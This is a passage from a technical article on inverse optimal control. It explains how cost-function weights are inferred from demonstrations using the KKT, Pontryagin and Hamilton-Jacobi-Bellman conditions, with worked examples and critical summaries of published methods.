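# Inverse optimal control: recovering cost functions from demonstrations, and the limits of the methods

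## The inverse problem and three ways to test whether behaviour is optimal

Inverse optimal control (IOC) is the problem of inferring an unknown cost function from behaviour that is assumed to minimise it. The analyst works from a record of how a system moved and which controls an expert applied to it. The expert can be a person or an existing controller whose designer never wrote down the trade-offs behind it. *Inverse Optimal Control and Inverse Noncooperative Dynamic Game Theory*, by Molloy, Inga Charaja and colleagues, lists applications that include human arm movement, the behaviour of pilots and drivers, and robots that mimic human experts.

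Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the problem of finding every cost, or performance index, for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with a single control, constant linear feedback and quadratic costs, and showed that one feedback law is often optimal under several costs. Bellman and Kalaba (1963) had posed nearly the same problem a year earlier in a RAND memorandum, *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, and solved some simple cases.

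All three men started from a complete control law, a rule that gives the control in every state. Today's analysts usually have only a recording of what the expert did in the states the system happened to visit.

### The forward problem and its inverse

The forward problem is ordinary optimal control. A system has a state x_k at step k (for a car, its position and speed), and somebody chooses a control u_k (steering, throttle). The dynamics then fix the next state:

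x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), starting from a given x_0.

Over a finite horizon of N steps, the total cost is a running cost ℓ summed over the steps plus a terminal cost ℓ_N on the final state:

J = Σ_{k=0}^{N−1} ℓ(x_k, u_k) + ℓ_N(x_N).

Solving the forward problem means finding the controls u_0, …, u_{N−1} that minimise J, often subject to limits g(x_k, u_k) ≤ 0 such as a maximum steering angle. In continuous time, a differential equation ẋ = f(x,u) replaces the step rule, and an integral up to time T replaces the sum.

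In the inverse problem the analyst knows the dynamics f, the limits g and usually the horizon, and has one or more demonstrations, meaning recorded sequences of the expert's states and controls. What the analyst lacks is the cost. A finite recording cannot pin down an arbitrary function, so nearly everyone assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of known features:

ℓ(x,u) = θ_1 φ_1(x,u) + … + θ_p φ_p(x,u).

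The features φ_i might be squared speed, squared control effort and squared distance from the middle of the lane, leaving only the weights θ_i unknown. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) uses a typical current formulation, with a known horizon, inequality constraints, a known feature vector and an unknown coefficient vector, where f, g and the features are all twice continuously differentiable. Treating the features as known is a large assumption, because if the expert cared about something that is not on the list, no choice of weights will reveal it.

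The weights also need a fixed scale. Doubling every θ_i doubles J without changing the best controls, and setting every θ_i to zero is useless because it makes all behaviour optimal. In *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems*, Molloy, Ford and Perez (2020) set the first weight to a positive constant, and note that one could instead fix the length of the whole weight vector. Fixing the first weight is simpler but assumes that the expert gives that feature some weight. Even with the scale fixed, several costs may fit the same data, and the cost is called identifiable if only one does.

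### Neighbouring problems with similar names

Computer scientists study almost the same problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning, where the unknown is a reward to maximise instead of a cost to minimise. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, write that the main difference is the model each field assumes. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, which in its standard form has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a table of transition probabilities, while IOC assumes a state-space model like the one above. In their view, the two fields have since merged and the names are practically interchangeable.

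*Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) makes a different distinction, in which the analyst has the optimal policy in IOC but only noisy demonstrations, and no access to the dynamics, in inverse reinforcement learning. This distinction does not fit the early literature very well. By Adams and colleagues' account, all three algorithms in Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, the first to offer methods for estimating the reward, require the transition function.

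A third related approach, imitation learning, fits a policy directly to the demonstrations without recovering the cost, which is often easier. The usual argument for recovering the cost anyway is that it can be optimised again if the dynamics change, whereas a policy is tied to the dynamics under which the expert acted. Experiments by Piot and colleagues in 2013, as summarised by Adams and colleagues, provide some evidence for this. Estimating a complicated reward made performance worse when the dynamics stayed the same, but the reward-based methods clearly did better once the experimenters perturbed the dynamics.

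"Inverse optimality" in the design of stabilising controllers is a different problem, with no expert or demonstrations. An engineer wants a feedback law that brings a nonlinear system to rest and is optimal for some sensible cost, without having to solve a hard optimal control problem. The engineer starts from a control-Lyapunov function, a positive function of the state that suitable controls can always make decrease, treats it as if it were the optimal remaining cost, and derives a controller and a matching cost from it. The aim is stability, and the cost is chosen to make the construction work.

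### A two-step example

The following problem is small enough to solve by hand. An object sits 10 units from where it should be, and each control moves it:

x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, x_0 = 10, for two steps.

The cost is q(x_1² + x_2²) + u_0² + u_1², with q = 1. Its two features are squared distance, with weight q, and squared control, with weight 1. Setting the control weight to 1 fixes the scale. The cost leaves out x_0² because the controls cannot change it.

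Since x_1 = 10 + u_0 and x_2 = x_1 + u_1, the cost depends on u_0 and u_1 alone. Setting its derivative with respect to u_1 to zero gives x_2 + u_1 = 0, so u_1 = −x_1/2: whatever the first move was, the second should cover half the remaining distance. Setting the derivative with respect to u_0 to zero gives x_1 + x_2 + u_0 = 0. With x_2 = x_1/2 this becomes u_0 = −1.5x_1, and hence x_1 = 10 − 1.5x_1. The solution is

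u_0 = −6, u_1 = −2, x_1 = 4, x_2 = 2,

with a total cost of 16 + 4 + 36 + 4 = 60. For comparison, doing nothing costs 200, and jumping the whole distance at once costs 100.

In the inverse problem, the analyst sees the states 10, 4, 2 and the controls −6, −2, knows the dynamics and the two features, and has to find q. This requires a way to check whether the trajectory is optimal for a candidate q. Optimal control theory provides three sets of conditions for doing so.

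### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

Put all the states and controls into one long vector z. The dynamics then become a list of equality constraints h_i(z) = 0, the limits become inequalities g_j(z) ≤ 0, and the forward problem is an ordinary constrained minimisation. At a minimum, given suitable regularity of the constraints, there must exist multipliers λ_i and μ_j such that

∇J(z) + Σ λ_i ∇h_i(z) + Σ μ_j ∇g_j(z) = 0, with μ_j ≥ 0 and μ_j g_j(z) = 0.

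These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. The equation means that any small change that would lower the cost would also break a constraint. Each multiplier is the rate at which the optimal cost would change if its constraint shifted slightly. The last condition sets a limit's multiplier to zero when the trajectory does not touch that limit.

The example has no inequalities and two dynamics constraints, x_0 + u_0 − x_1 = 0 and x_1 + u_1 − x_2 = 0, with multipliers λ_1 and λ_2. Differentiating with respect to each unknown in turn gives four equations:

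- for u_0: 2u_0 + λ_1 = 0
- for u_1: 2u_1 + λ_2 = 0
- for x_1: 2qx_1 + λ_2 − λ_1 = 0
- for x_2: 2qx_2 − λ_2 = 0

With q = 1 and the trajectory above, λ_1 = 12 and λ_2 = 4 satisfy all four equations. Once the analyst substitutes the recorded states and controls, the equations are linear in the unknowns q, λ_1 and λ_2, which matters a great deal for the inverse problem. The derivative equations remain linear in the unknowns even when the dynamics and features are nonlinear, as long as the cost is a weighted sum of the features.

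In general the KKT conditions are only necessary. They are also sufficient for a global minimum when the problem is convex, for instance when J is convex, the dynamics are linear and the functions g_j are convex. The example with q = 1 is convex, so the four equations are enough to determine whether the behaviour is optimal.

### Pontryagin's minimum principle

The minimum principle organises the same kind of test by time. Its central object is the Hamiltonian, the running cost of the present step plus the next state priced by a vector λ, called the costate:

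H(x, u, λ) = ℓ(x,u) + λᵀ f(x,u).

Along an optimal trajectory the costates obey a recursion that runs backwards from the end, and where no control limit is active, the control is a stationary point of H:

λ_k = ∂H/∂x and ∂H/∂u = 0, both taken at (x_k, u_k, λ_{k+1}), with λ_N = ∂ℓ_N/∂x.

In discrete time and without inequality constraints, these are the KKT equations in another order. *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines the costates as the multipliers on the dynamics. In the example, the recursion gives λ_2 = 2x_2 = 4 and then λ_1 = 2x_1 + λ_2 = 12, the same values as before.

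In continuous time, the costate follows the differential equation λ̇ = −∂H/∂x, and the principle is stronger because the optimal control must minimise H at every moment over all allowed controls, including ones far from the control used. This minimisation requirement does not generally carry over to discrete time. For a convex set of allowed controls, Molloy, Ford and Perez use a weaker inequality, (∂H/∂u)ᵀ(ū − u_k) ≥ 0 for every allowed ū, which means that no allowed direction lowers H to first order. Where the control lies strictly inside its limits, the inequality reduces to ∂H/∂u = 0.

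Pontryagin's conditions, too, are only necessary. A positive second derivative of H with respect to u does not make them sufficient, although *Solvability of the Inverse Optimal Control problem based on the minimum principle* (Islam, Herrmann and Carrasco, 2024) states that it does. Suppose q is −1/2 in the two-step example, so that distance is rewarded. The controls −30 and −20 lead to the states −20 and −40, with costates λ_1 = 60 and λ_2 = 40. Every equation holds, the second derivative of H is 2, and each control minimises H globally. Yet this trajectory has a cost of 300, while doing nothing has a cost of −100. In continuous time, with ẋ = u, x(0) = 0 and running cost u² − x², staying at zero passes the test on any horizon longer than π/2, although moving away can give a negative total cost. The test fails in both cases because the condition on H compares controls at one instant with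 the costate held fixed, rather than whole trajectories.

In the inverse problem, a cost can therefore pass the test without explaining the behaviour. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) raises a milder form of this objection, arguing that methods based on Pontryagin's principle find a cost for which the observed trajectories are only locally optimal, so a controller designed from that cost is not guaranteed to perform well.

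### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

Certifying a global optimum takes information about the alternatives, which the value function supplies. V_k(x) is the lowest cost still achievable from state x at step k. Bellman's equation links each step to the next:

V_k(x) = min_u [ ℓ(x,u) + V_{k+1}(f(x,u)) ], with V_N(x) = ℓ_N(x).

The best achievable cost from here is the cheapest combination of one step's cost and the best achievable cost from wherever that step leads. The equation has to hold at every state, visited or not. Its continuous-time counterpart is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation, a partial differential equation for V(t,x):

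−∂V/∂t = min_u [ ℓ(x,u) + (∂V/∂x)ᵀ f(x,u) ].

In the example, V_2(x) = x². One step earlier, V_1(x) = 1.5x², with optimal control u = −0.5x. At the start, V_0(x) = 0.6x², with u = −0.6x. From x = 10 this gives a cost of 60 and a first control of −6, as before. From any starting point, the best control is u_k = −K_k x_k, with feedback gains K_0 = 0.6 and K_1 = 0.5.

The certificate comes from comparing an arbitrary control with the minimum at each step. Suppose that some function V has the right terminal value and satisfies V_k(x) ≤ ℓ(x,u) + V_{k+1}(f(x,u)) for all states and controls. Adding up these inequalities along any trajectory shows that its total cost is at least V_0(x_0). If the demonstration turns every one of them into an equality, its cost is exactly V_0(x_0), and nothing can beat it. For the example with q = 1, the sum works out to

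J = 60 + 2.5(u_0 + 6)² + 2(u_1 + x_1/2)²

for any controls whatsoever, so 60 is plainly the minimum. With q = −1/2 the construction fails, as it should. V_1(x) is then −1.5x², and u² − 1.5(x + u)² has no lower bound in u, so there is no finite V_0.

Liberzon's textbook on optimal control (2011) proves the continuous-time version for a continuously differentiable V. Recent work on the inverse problem uses the inequality form directly. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) shows that, for costs that discount future steps, the expert's policy is optimal if such an inequality holds, with equality where the policy goes.

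V is hard to compute because it is a function on the whole state space. For a finite problem with S states and M controls, Liberzon estimates that trying every control sequence over T steps takes on the order of M^T · T operations, while working backwards with Bellman's equation takes about S · M · T. This saves many operations on a long horizon, but S grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so six variables with ten levels each give a million states. With continuous states, the analyst has to solve the HJB equation or approximate its solution. Even for ẋ = u with running cost x⁴ + u⁴ on a finite horizon, Liberzon obtains an equation that appears difficult to solve.

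### How costates and the value function are related

Where the value function is differentiable, the costate is its gradient along the optimal trajectory: λ_k = ∂V_k/∂x at x_k. In the example, the slope of V_1 is 3x, which is 12 at x_1 = 4, and the slope of V_2 is 2x, which is 4 at x_2 = 2. These are λ_1 and λ_2. So λ_1 = 12 means that starting the second step slightly further out would add about 12 units of cost per unit of distance. (Liberzon has a minus sign here, because he maximises a Hamiltonian with the opposite sign on the cost.)

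The tests differ in strength because costates contain the slope of V along one path, while the HJB equation involves V everywhere. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes the minimum principle as local along a trajectory and the HJB equation as global across the state space.

The identity fails where V has a kink. Liberzon gives the example ẋ = xu, with u between −1 and 1 and the final state x(T) as the only cost. When x is positive, the best control is −1, which shrinks the state. When x is negative, it is +1, which makes the state more negative. V therefore has slope e^{−(T−t)} for positive x and e^{T−t} for negative x, and no gradient at x = 0. A system that starts at zero stays there under any control, so every control is optimal, and each has its own costate, which can lie anywhere between the two slopes. Such kinks are typical of problems with bounded controls and a terminal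 cost, and the HJB equation then needs a generalised notion of solution. A related problem arises when the state is constrained. Bettiol and Vinter, in *Sensitivity Relations for Optimal Control Problems with State Constraints*, study problems where the costate need not be unique, and show only that some choice of costate has the gradient interpretation. An analyst who estimates costates from data may well find a different one.

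### Residual methods and bilevel methods

There are two ways to estimate the weights. A residual method inserts the demonstration into one of the three sets of conditions and picks the weights that minimise the residual, which is the amount by which the demonstration violates those conditions. It does not require solving the forward problem. A bilevel method solves the forward problem in an inner optimisation, which computes the optimal trajectory for the current weights, while an outer optimisation adjusts the weights until that trajectory resembles the demonstration.

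In the example, q = 2 is a wrong guess, and residual and bilevel methods measure the error in different units. A residual method uses the recorded states to compute λ_2 = 8 and λ_1 = 24. The left-hand sides of the two control equations, which should be zero, are then 2u_0 + λ_1 = 12 and 2u_1 + λ_2 = 4. A bilevel method solves the forward problem with q = 2 and gets u_0 ≈ −7.27 and u_1 ≈ −1.82, with states of about 2.73 and 0.91 where the demonstration has 4 and 2. When some q fits exactly, as here, both errors are zero at that value. When none does, the two methods can select different weights, because a small violation of the equations need not correspond to a small distance between trajectories.

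The choice is largely a trade-off between computing time and what the estimate means. Jin and colleagues trace the residual idea to a 2011 paper by Keshavarz and colleagues that used the KKT conditions, with later versions using Pontryagin's principle. They say the motivation was to avoid the heavy computation of solving the forward problem repeatedly. A bilevel method measures whether the recovered cost function reproduces the behaviour, which is what most users care about, but only if its inner solver finds the global optimum. This is far from assured for nonlinear systems.

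## KKT methods: choosing the weights that best satisfy the optimality equations

A KKT method is a residual method based on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. When the cost is a weighted sum of known features, the method estimates the weights by solving a single convex optimisation problem.

### From a recording to a least-squares problem

Let z again be the vector of all states x_1, …, x_N and controls u_0, …, u_{N−1}, and let Φ_i(z) be the total of feature i over the horizon. The Lagrangian adds every constraint to the cost, each times its multiplier:

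L = Σ θ_i Φ_i(z) + Σ λ_i h_i(z) + Σ μ_j g_j(z).

Once the analyst inserts the recorded trajectory ẑ, every gradient becomes a fixed column of numbers, and the condition that L has zero gradient in z becomes

A_Φ θ + A_h λ + A_g μ = 0,

where the columns of the three matrices are the gradients of the features, the dynamics constraints and the limits, all evaluated at ẑ. The equation is linear in θ, λ and μ together. The feasibility conditions contain no unknowns, so they drop out. Complementarity becomes simple too: g_j(ẑ) is now a number, and wherever it is not zero, μ_j must be.

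Real demonstrations rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so the analyst minimises the squared length of its left-hand side, with μ_j ≥ 0, complementarity and some rule that fixes the scale. If there are no limits and one weight is fixed, this is ordinary least squares. Sign constraints turn it into a quadratic program, which is still convex and easy to solve. With several demonstrations, the analyst sums their squared residuals, using the same θ for all and separate multipliers for each.

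With n state variables and m controls there are (n + m)N equations. The dynamics multipliers use up nN of them, which leaves mN equations to determine the weights. The two-step example has four equations and two multipliers, so two equations are left for q. The state equations give λ_2 = 2qx_2 and λ_1 = 2q(x_1 + x_2). Substituting these into the control equations and halving gives

u_1 + q x_2 = 0 and u_0 + q(x_1 + x_2) = 0.

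With the recorded states 10, 4, 2 and controls −6, −2, these become −2 + 2q = 0 and −6 + 6q = 0. Both give q = 1. One equation is enough to find q, so the second is a check on the assumed cost.

### Fixing the scale

The analyst usually excludes the all-zero cost by fixing one weight, the sum of the weights, or the length of the weight vector. All these rules give the same cost up to scale if the data fit some cost exactly, but otherwise the choice of rule can change the answer a great deal.

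Suppose that the expert in the two-step problem dawdles and then rushes, with controls −2 and −6 and states 10, 8, 2. Let the control weight r be unknown as well. The two equations are now −2r + 10q = 0, which requires q/r = 0.2, and −6r + 2q = 0, which requires q/r = 3. Minimising the squared residual of all four KKT equations gives:

| Rule | q | r | q/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 |
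| q² + r² = 1 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| q + r = 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| q = 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 7.7 |

The residual consists of weighted gradients, so shrinking a weight tends to shrink the residual. A fixed weight cannot shrink, so the estimate is biased towards whichever feature the analyst fixed. This case is extreme because neither feature explains the behaviour, but features often fit real human demonstrations poorly too.

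Fixing the length of the weight vector or the sum of the weights treats the features alike, although the result still depends on the features' units. A common choice is to require non-negative weights that sum to one, which form a convex set. Vectors of length one do not form a convex set, which makes the problem harder to solve when there are sign constraints.

Neither rule excludes every useless cost. If some combination of features is constant, it makes all behaviour optimal and has zero residual. A feature can also have zero residual if its gradient vanishes on the recording, such as squared distance from the target at the final step when the demonstration ends exactly on the target. Putting all the weight on this feature then fits the optimality equations perfectly but explains nothing about the route.

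### From convex programs to walking and manipulation

*Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, 2011) introduced the method for convex optimisation problems in general, including models of consumer purchases and network flows. Because the forward problems are convex, a zero residual proves that the recovered objective explains the data. A large residual after fitting suggests that the assumed optimisation problem is a bad model of the behaviour.

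In their control example, Keshavarz and colleagues simulated a linear system with ten states, four limited inputs and random disturbances. The expert was a receding-horizon controller, which solves a planning problem at every step and applies only the first control. They took the running cost as known and used 100 steps of data to fit a quadratic approximation to the remaining cost. A much simpler controller built from this approximation had an average cost of 173.4 over 1,000 steps, against 173.0 for the original. This is a good result for simplifying a controller, but it gives little evidence about whether the method can recover an unknown running cost.

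Puydupin-Jamin, Johnson and Bretl (2012), in *A Convex Approach to Inverse Optimal Control*, extended the idea to trajectories of nonlinear systems. They modelled a walking person as a unicycle with a position and a heading, controlled by its forward speed u_1 and turning rate u_2. The running cost was c·u_1² + u_2², up to a constant. The weight on turning was fixed at 1 to set the scale, so c was the only unknown weight.

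They first simulated trajectories with c = 3.7 and added noise to the states, with standard deviations from 0.00001 to 0.01. The method recovered c at every noise level, but it needed a longer stretch of trajectory when the noise was greater. However, each test trajectory was the average of 60 noisy measurements, which removes most of the noise before the method starts. The computation took 0.032 seconds.

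The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people walked across a gymnasium to a porch whose position and orientation varied. Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues estimated c from one recorded path and then from 15. The predicted paths looked closer to the recorded ones when they used 15. Their residual left out the requirement to arrive at the porch, so the reconstructed path could miss it. They then corrected this by adjusting the initial multipliers with gradient descent. Estimation and reconstruction together took 0.076 seconds for one path and 16 seconds for 15.

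There is little evidence for the walking model itself. The study compares the paths by eye, attributes the remaining mismatch to the unicycle model, and leaves a comparison with other methods to future work. It also explicitly leaves open the conditions under which the method recovers the cost perfectly. The study does establish that the method is fast and applies to nonconvex problems, where a zero residual no longer proves optimality.

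### Robot manipulation with contacts

Opening a door requires the gripper to stay on the handle. Minimising a cost that includes the distance between them does not guarantee that the distance reaches zero, so Englert, Vien and Toussaint (2017), in *Inverse KKT*, treat contacts as equality constraints, and collision avoidance and joint limits as inequalities.

They also removed the multipliers from the optimisation. For fixed weights w, the multipliers that minimise the squared residual have a closed formula. Substituting it leaves an objective in the weights alone, wᵀΛw, where Λ comes from the demonstrations. Geometrically, the formula deletes the part of the cost gradient that the active constraints can balance, and what remains is the residual. The weights then solve a quadratic program:

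minimise wᵀΛw subject to w ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1.

The condition w ≥ 0 addresses their main objection to the method of Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues, that it allows zero or negative weights. The closed formula, however, does not force the multipliers of the inequalities to be non-negative.

The features are made by hand. The analyst lists quantities that might matter, such as the position of the gripper relative to the handle at a given moment. Quantities that take the same value in all demonstrations become equality constraints, and the rest become candidates for the cost. (A variant replaces the hand-made features with a kernel, but it generalised badly.)

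In the first experiment, a point had to reach a goal while touching a line on the way. Englert and colleagues trained inverse KKT on four motions, tested it on eight, and compared it with a 2012 method by Levine and Koltun. That method has no constraints, so the contact was included as one of its cost features. Inverse KKT had a lower error on the test motions (0.47 against 0.65) and a higher one on the training motions (0.027 against 0.015). With so few motions, these errors don't clearly favor either method. Inverse KKT was clearly more accurate in the contact, touching the line to within rounding error while the other method missed it by about 0.001.

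The second comparison was with a bilevel method, on the task of sliding a box across a table with a two-fingered hand. The problem had three synthetic demonstrations and 537 unknown parameters.

| Method | Squared distance from the demonstrations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse KKT | 0.00021 | 49 seconds |
| Bilevel, derivative-free outer search | 0.00542 | 7,117 seconds |

The bilevel method minimises the same distance that the table reports, yet its result was 26 times worse, so its search cannot have found the best weights. Searching over 537 parameters without derivatives is a weak baseline, and the result should not count against bilevel methods in general. The experiment also used purely geometric motions and did not simulate the physics of sliding.

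Englert and colleagues then taught a real two-armed robot, a PR2, by guiding its arm by hand. After two demonstrations of opening a door, it could open the door from other starting positions and to other angles. After two demonstrations on two of a shelf's four drawers, it could close all four. They give no success rates, but generalising from two examples is impressive. The constraints and hand-made features probably explain much of this.

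A further test showed how much the method relies on optimal demonstrations. A simulated arm with seven joints had to hold its hand near a target for part of a motion. When Englert and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation above 0.00002 to the demonstrations, the recovered cost no longer brought the hand within a centimetre of the target. Noise had less effect in the unicycle test, where the analysts had only one weight to estimate and averaged 60 measurements.

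### Why active constraints matter

A limit is active when the trajectory touches it. Suppose that the expert in the two-step problem can move at most 5 units at a time. With q = 1 the best controls are now −5 and −2.5, and the states are 10, 5, 2.5. The limit on the first move has a multiplier μ, and the two control equations become

−10 + 15q − μ = 0 and −5 + 5q = 0.

The second equation gives q = 1, and the first then gives μ = 5. An analyst who does not know about the limit sets μ to zero. The first equation then requires q = 2/3, the second still requires q = 1, and the least-squares estimate is about 0.67. This estimate understates how much the expert cares about distance, because the analyst has treated the effect of the limit as a preference.

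The opposite mistake discards evidence. Suppose the analyst wrongly believes that both controls in the original recording, −6 and −2, were at their limits. Each equation then gains a free multiplier, and every q of 1 or more fits, because a limit would explain why the expert did not move further.

Noise makes the first mistake almost inevitable. If the true control is at its limit of −5, a sensor might report −4.98 or −5.03. Neither value is exactly on the limit, so complementarity sets the multiplier to zero. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* points out that with Gaussian noise this happens with probability one at every step, so the standard method drops the inequality constraints without warning. The formulation of Keshavarz and colleagues is less sensitive to this noise because it penalises the product μ_j g_j instead of requiring it to be zero, so a measurement close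 to the limit adds only a small penalty.

A simple repair is to treat every recorded violation as if it lay exactly on the limit. This fixes the reading of −5.03 but not the one of −4.98. The 2025 paper proposes a more thorough repair, based on exact penalties, that replaces each limit g ≤ 0 with a cost term ρ·max(0, g). If ρ is at least as large as the limit's multiplier (5 in the example), any solution of the original problem also solves the new one. The analyst does not know the multiplier, but can estimate ρ along with the other weights. On perfect data, the estimated cost is the same as before.

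The advantage appears when the recordings are noisy. Averaging max(0, g) over Gaussian noise smooths its corner into a curve, and the curve's slope determines the degree to which a limit counts as active. The slope is one half when the average recording lies on the limit and close to zero when the average is several standard deviations inside it. A limit that the data narrowly miss therefore still enters the equations. The method needs linear limits, a known noise level and a cut-off below which a limit counts as inactive.

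The simulations used three systems, each with one upper limit on a control, ten demonstrations per estimate and ten repetitions. The true weights lay between 3 and 10. With control noise at 5% of the mean control, the average root-mean-square errors in the weights were:

| System | Standard inverse KKT | Violations moved to the limit | Exact penalty, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, spring and damper | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
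| Inverted pendulum | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Simple car model | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |

With almost no noise, all three methods were nearly exact. At 5% noise, the standard method had an error of 373, which makes its estimate worthless. The simple repair did slightly better than the exact penalty on the first system but was nearly useless on the second. The smoothed method also stayed accurate when the analyst's value for the car's length was wrong by up to 5%. The method still uses least squares, which is generally biased when the data are noisy.

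### When the limits themselves are unknown

The methods so far assume that the analyst knows the limits. For a human arm, the analyst often doesn't know them in advance, such as how far a person is willing to turn a shoulder. In *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2019) infer the limits from the data. They find the smallest convex region that contains all recorded states and controls, and treat each of its faces as a candidate limit. The KKT program then estimates the weights and multipliers together. A candidate with a large total multiplier is probably a real limit. If the multiplier is zero, the trajectory would have been the same without that limit.

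They tested this on a simulated pendulum with a torque limit of 5 newton-metres. In two-second segments that reached the limit, the program gave the candidate limit of 5 a positive multiplier and recovered the weights almost exactly. In later segments, where the torque stayed lower, it correctly rejected the largest recorded torque as a limit. Without candidate limits, the estimates were wrong for the segments that reached the limit.

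The same paper addresses the error caused by assuming the wrong horizon. If an analyst sees only the first move of the two-step example, from 10 to 4, and assumes that the expert planned no further, the equation is −6 + 4q = 0, which gives q = 1.5. Menner and colleagues avoid this error by requiring the segment to end where the recording ends, which adds a free multiplier ν to account for whatever the expert was planning next. With both moves recorded, the equations are −6 + 6q + ν = 0 and −2 + 2q + ν = 0, and subtracting one from the other gives q = 1 regardless of the later plan. For the pendulum, half a second of data was enough with this end condition, whereas the estimate without it was still wrong after 1,000 seconds.

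In their experiment with people, a robot displaced one end of a jointed wooden object and a person moved the other end to restore two of its joint angles. Three people did this 15 times each. Menner and colleagues fitted a quadratic cost to the first 1.2 seconds of each movement and predicted each trial from the other 14. Adding the inferred limits, which were mostly on the shoulder, reduced the average error for all three people, from 0.96 to 0.78 degrees for the first, 3.26 to 2.45 for the second and 1.87 to 1.56 for the third. These reductions are smaller than the variation between trials.

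*Inverse Optimal Control for Dynamic Systems with Inequality Constraints* (Chen, Baček and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler set of candidate limits, the largest and smallest recorded value of each variable, and lengthens the segment until the average residual is small. A small residual doesn't prove that the cost is correct, because extra multipliers make the equations easier to fit. Candidate limits also don't solve the noise problem. If the expert stays at a limit for ten steps, noise will usually leave only the most extreme reading on the boundary, and complementarity will set the multipliers for the other nine to zero. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) also uses the KKT conditions to infer unknown constraints, which suggests that constraint inference has become a research problem of its own.

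### Linear systems with an unknown model

All these methods need a model of the dynamics, because the gradients of the dynamics constraints appear in the equations. For linear systems, *3DIOC* (Qu, He and Duan, 2024) replaces the model with a second recording, one trajectory of the same system under varied inputs. Unlike the expert's demonstration, this trajectory need not be optimal for any cost function.

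Sums and multiples of trajectories of a linear system are also trajectories. If the inputs were varied enough, every possible trajectory of a given length is a combination of the windows of that length in the exploratory recording. Qu and colleagues use this to compute a predictor directly from the data:

y = K_p z_ini + K_f u.

Here u and y are the stacked inputs and outputs, and z_ini is a short initial piece of the demonstration, which stands in for the unknown initial state. The cost is a sum of terms yᵀQy + uᵀRu with unknown matrices Q and R. Since y is now a function of u, the problem has no constraints and no multipliers, and the condition for an optimum is

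K_fᵀ Q̄ y + R̄ u = 0,

where Q̄ and R̄ repeat Q and R along their diagonals. This is linear in the unknown matrices. In the two-step example, K_f has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the condition reduces to the same two equations for q as before.

In a noise-free simulation with three states, two inputs and three outputs, the method had a relative error of 0.076 after an exploratory recording of 50 steps. A pipeline that first identified the model and then the cost had an error of 0.279 with 100 steps and 0.035 with 1,000. Qu and colleagues conclude that their method is more accurate with less data. This is true for short recordings, but the pipeline was more accurate when it had 1,000 steps. The pipeline was at a disadvantage because it had to estimate the states from the outputs.

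With noisy demonstrations the errors were mostly low but occasionally very large. Qu and colleagues explain how the KKT residual r, the left-hand side of the condition above, relates to the error that a bilevel method minimises. The recorded controls differ from the optimal ones by H⁻¹r, where H = K_fᵀQ̄K_f + R̄ measures how sharply the cost curves. In the two-step example with the wrong guess q = 2, r is (6, 2) and H⁻¹r is (1.27, −0.18), which is the difference between the recorded controls, −6 and −2, and the bilevel solution, −7.27 and −1.82. In directions where the cost is nearly flat, H⁻¹ is large, so a tiny residual can correspond to a big difference in behaviour. Qu and colleagues therefore recommend the KKT version for clean data and a bilevel version when there is noise.

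## Pontryagin methods: estimating the weights together with the costates

A Pontryagin method is a residual method based on the minimum principle. It uses a demonstration to estimate both the cost weights and the costates along the recorded path. In discrete time and without limits, its equations are the KKT equations written in order of time. Each costate determines its neighbour, so the analyst can eliminate all but one of them. The analyst can then learn from part of a trajectory, or update the estimate while the expert is still acting.

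### The costate equations for a weighted sum of features

For a weighted sum of features, the Hamiltonian is

H(x, u, λ) = Σ θ_i φ_i(x,u) + λᵀ f(x,u).

To derive the conditions, attach the multiplier λ_{k+1} to the constraint f(x_k, u_k) − x_{k+1} = 0 and differentiate the Lagrangian. The state x_k appears in the running cost of step k, in f(x_k, u_k), and with a minus sign in the previous step's constraint, whose multiplier is λ_k. The control u_k appears only in the running cost and in f(x_k, u_k). Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

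λ_k = Σ θ_i ∂φ_i/∂x + (∂f/∂x)ᵀ λ_{k+1} (the costate recursion),

0 = Σ θ_i ∂φ_i/∂u + (∂f/∂u)ᵀ λ_{k+1} (the stationarity condition),

with all derivatives taken at (x_k, u_k). On a recorded trajectory, both equations are again linear in the unknowns. The recorded control shows what the next state was worth to the expert. The recursion splits that value into the cost of being in the state and the cost of everything that follows.

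In the two-step example, with states 10, 4, 2 and controls −6, −2, the recursion gives λ_2 = 4q and λ_1 = 12q. The controls require λ_2 = 4 and λ_1 = 12, so q = 1, as before.

Suppose now that the recording stops after the first move. The control −6 still gives λ_1 = 12, but the recursion becomes

12 = 8q + λ_2,

and λ_2 is unknown. The true values q = 1 and λ_2 = 4 fit, but so do q = 1.5 and λ_2 = 0, the earlier estimate for an expert who planned no further. So do q = 0.5 and λ_2 = 8, for an expert who minds the present distance less and the future more. The second control resolves this. It gives λ_2 = 4 and hence q = 1, whether or not the expert planned a third move.

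### Continuous time

In continuous time the costate is a function λ(t), so the analyst has to estimate a whole curve along with the weights. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, showed how to do this without solving the forward problem. Their two residuals are the left-hand sides of

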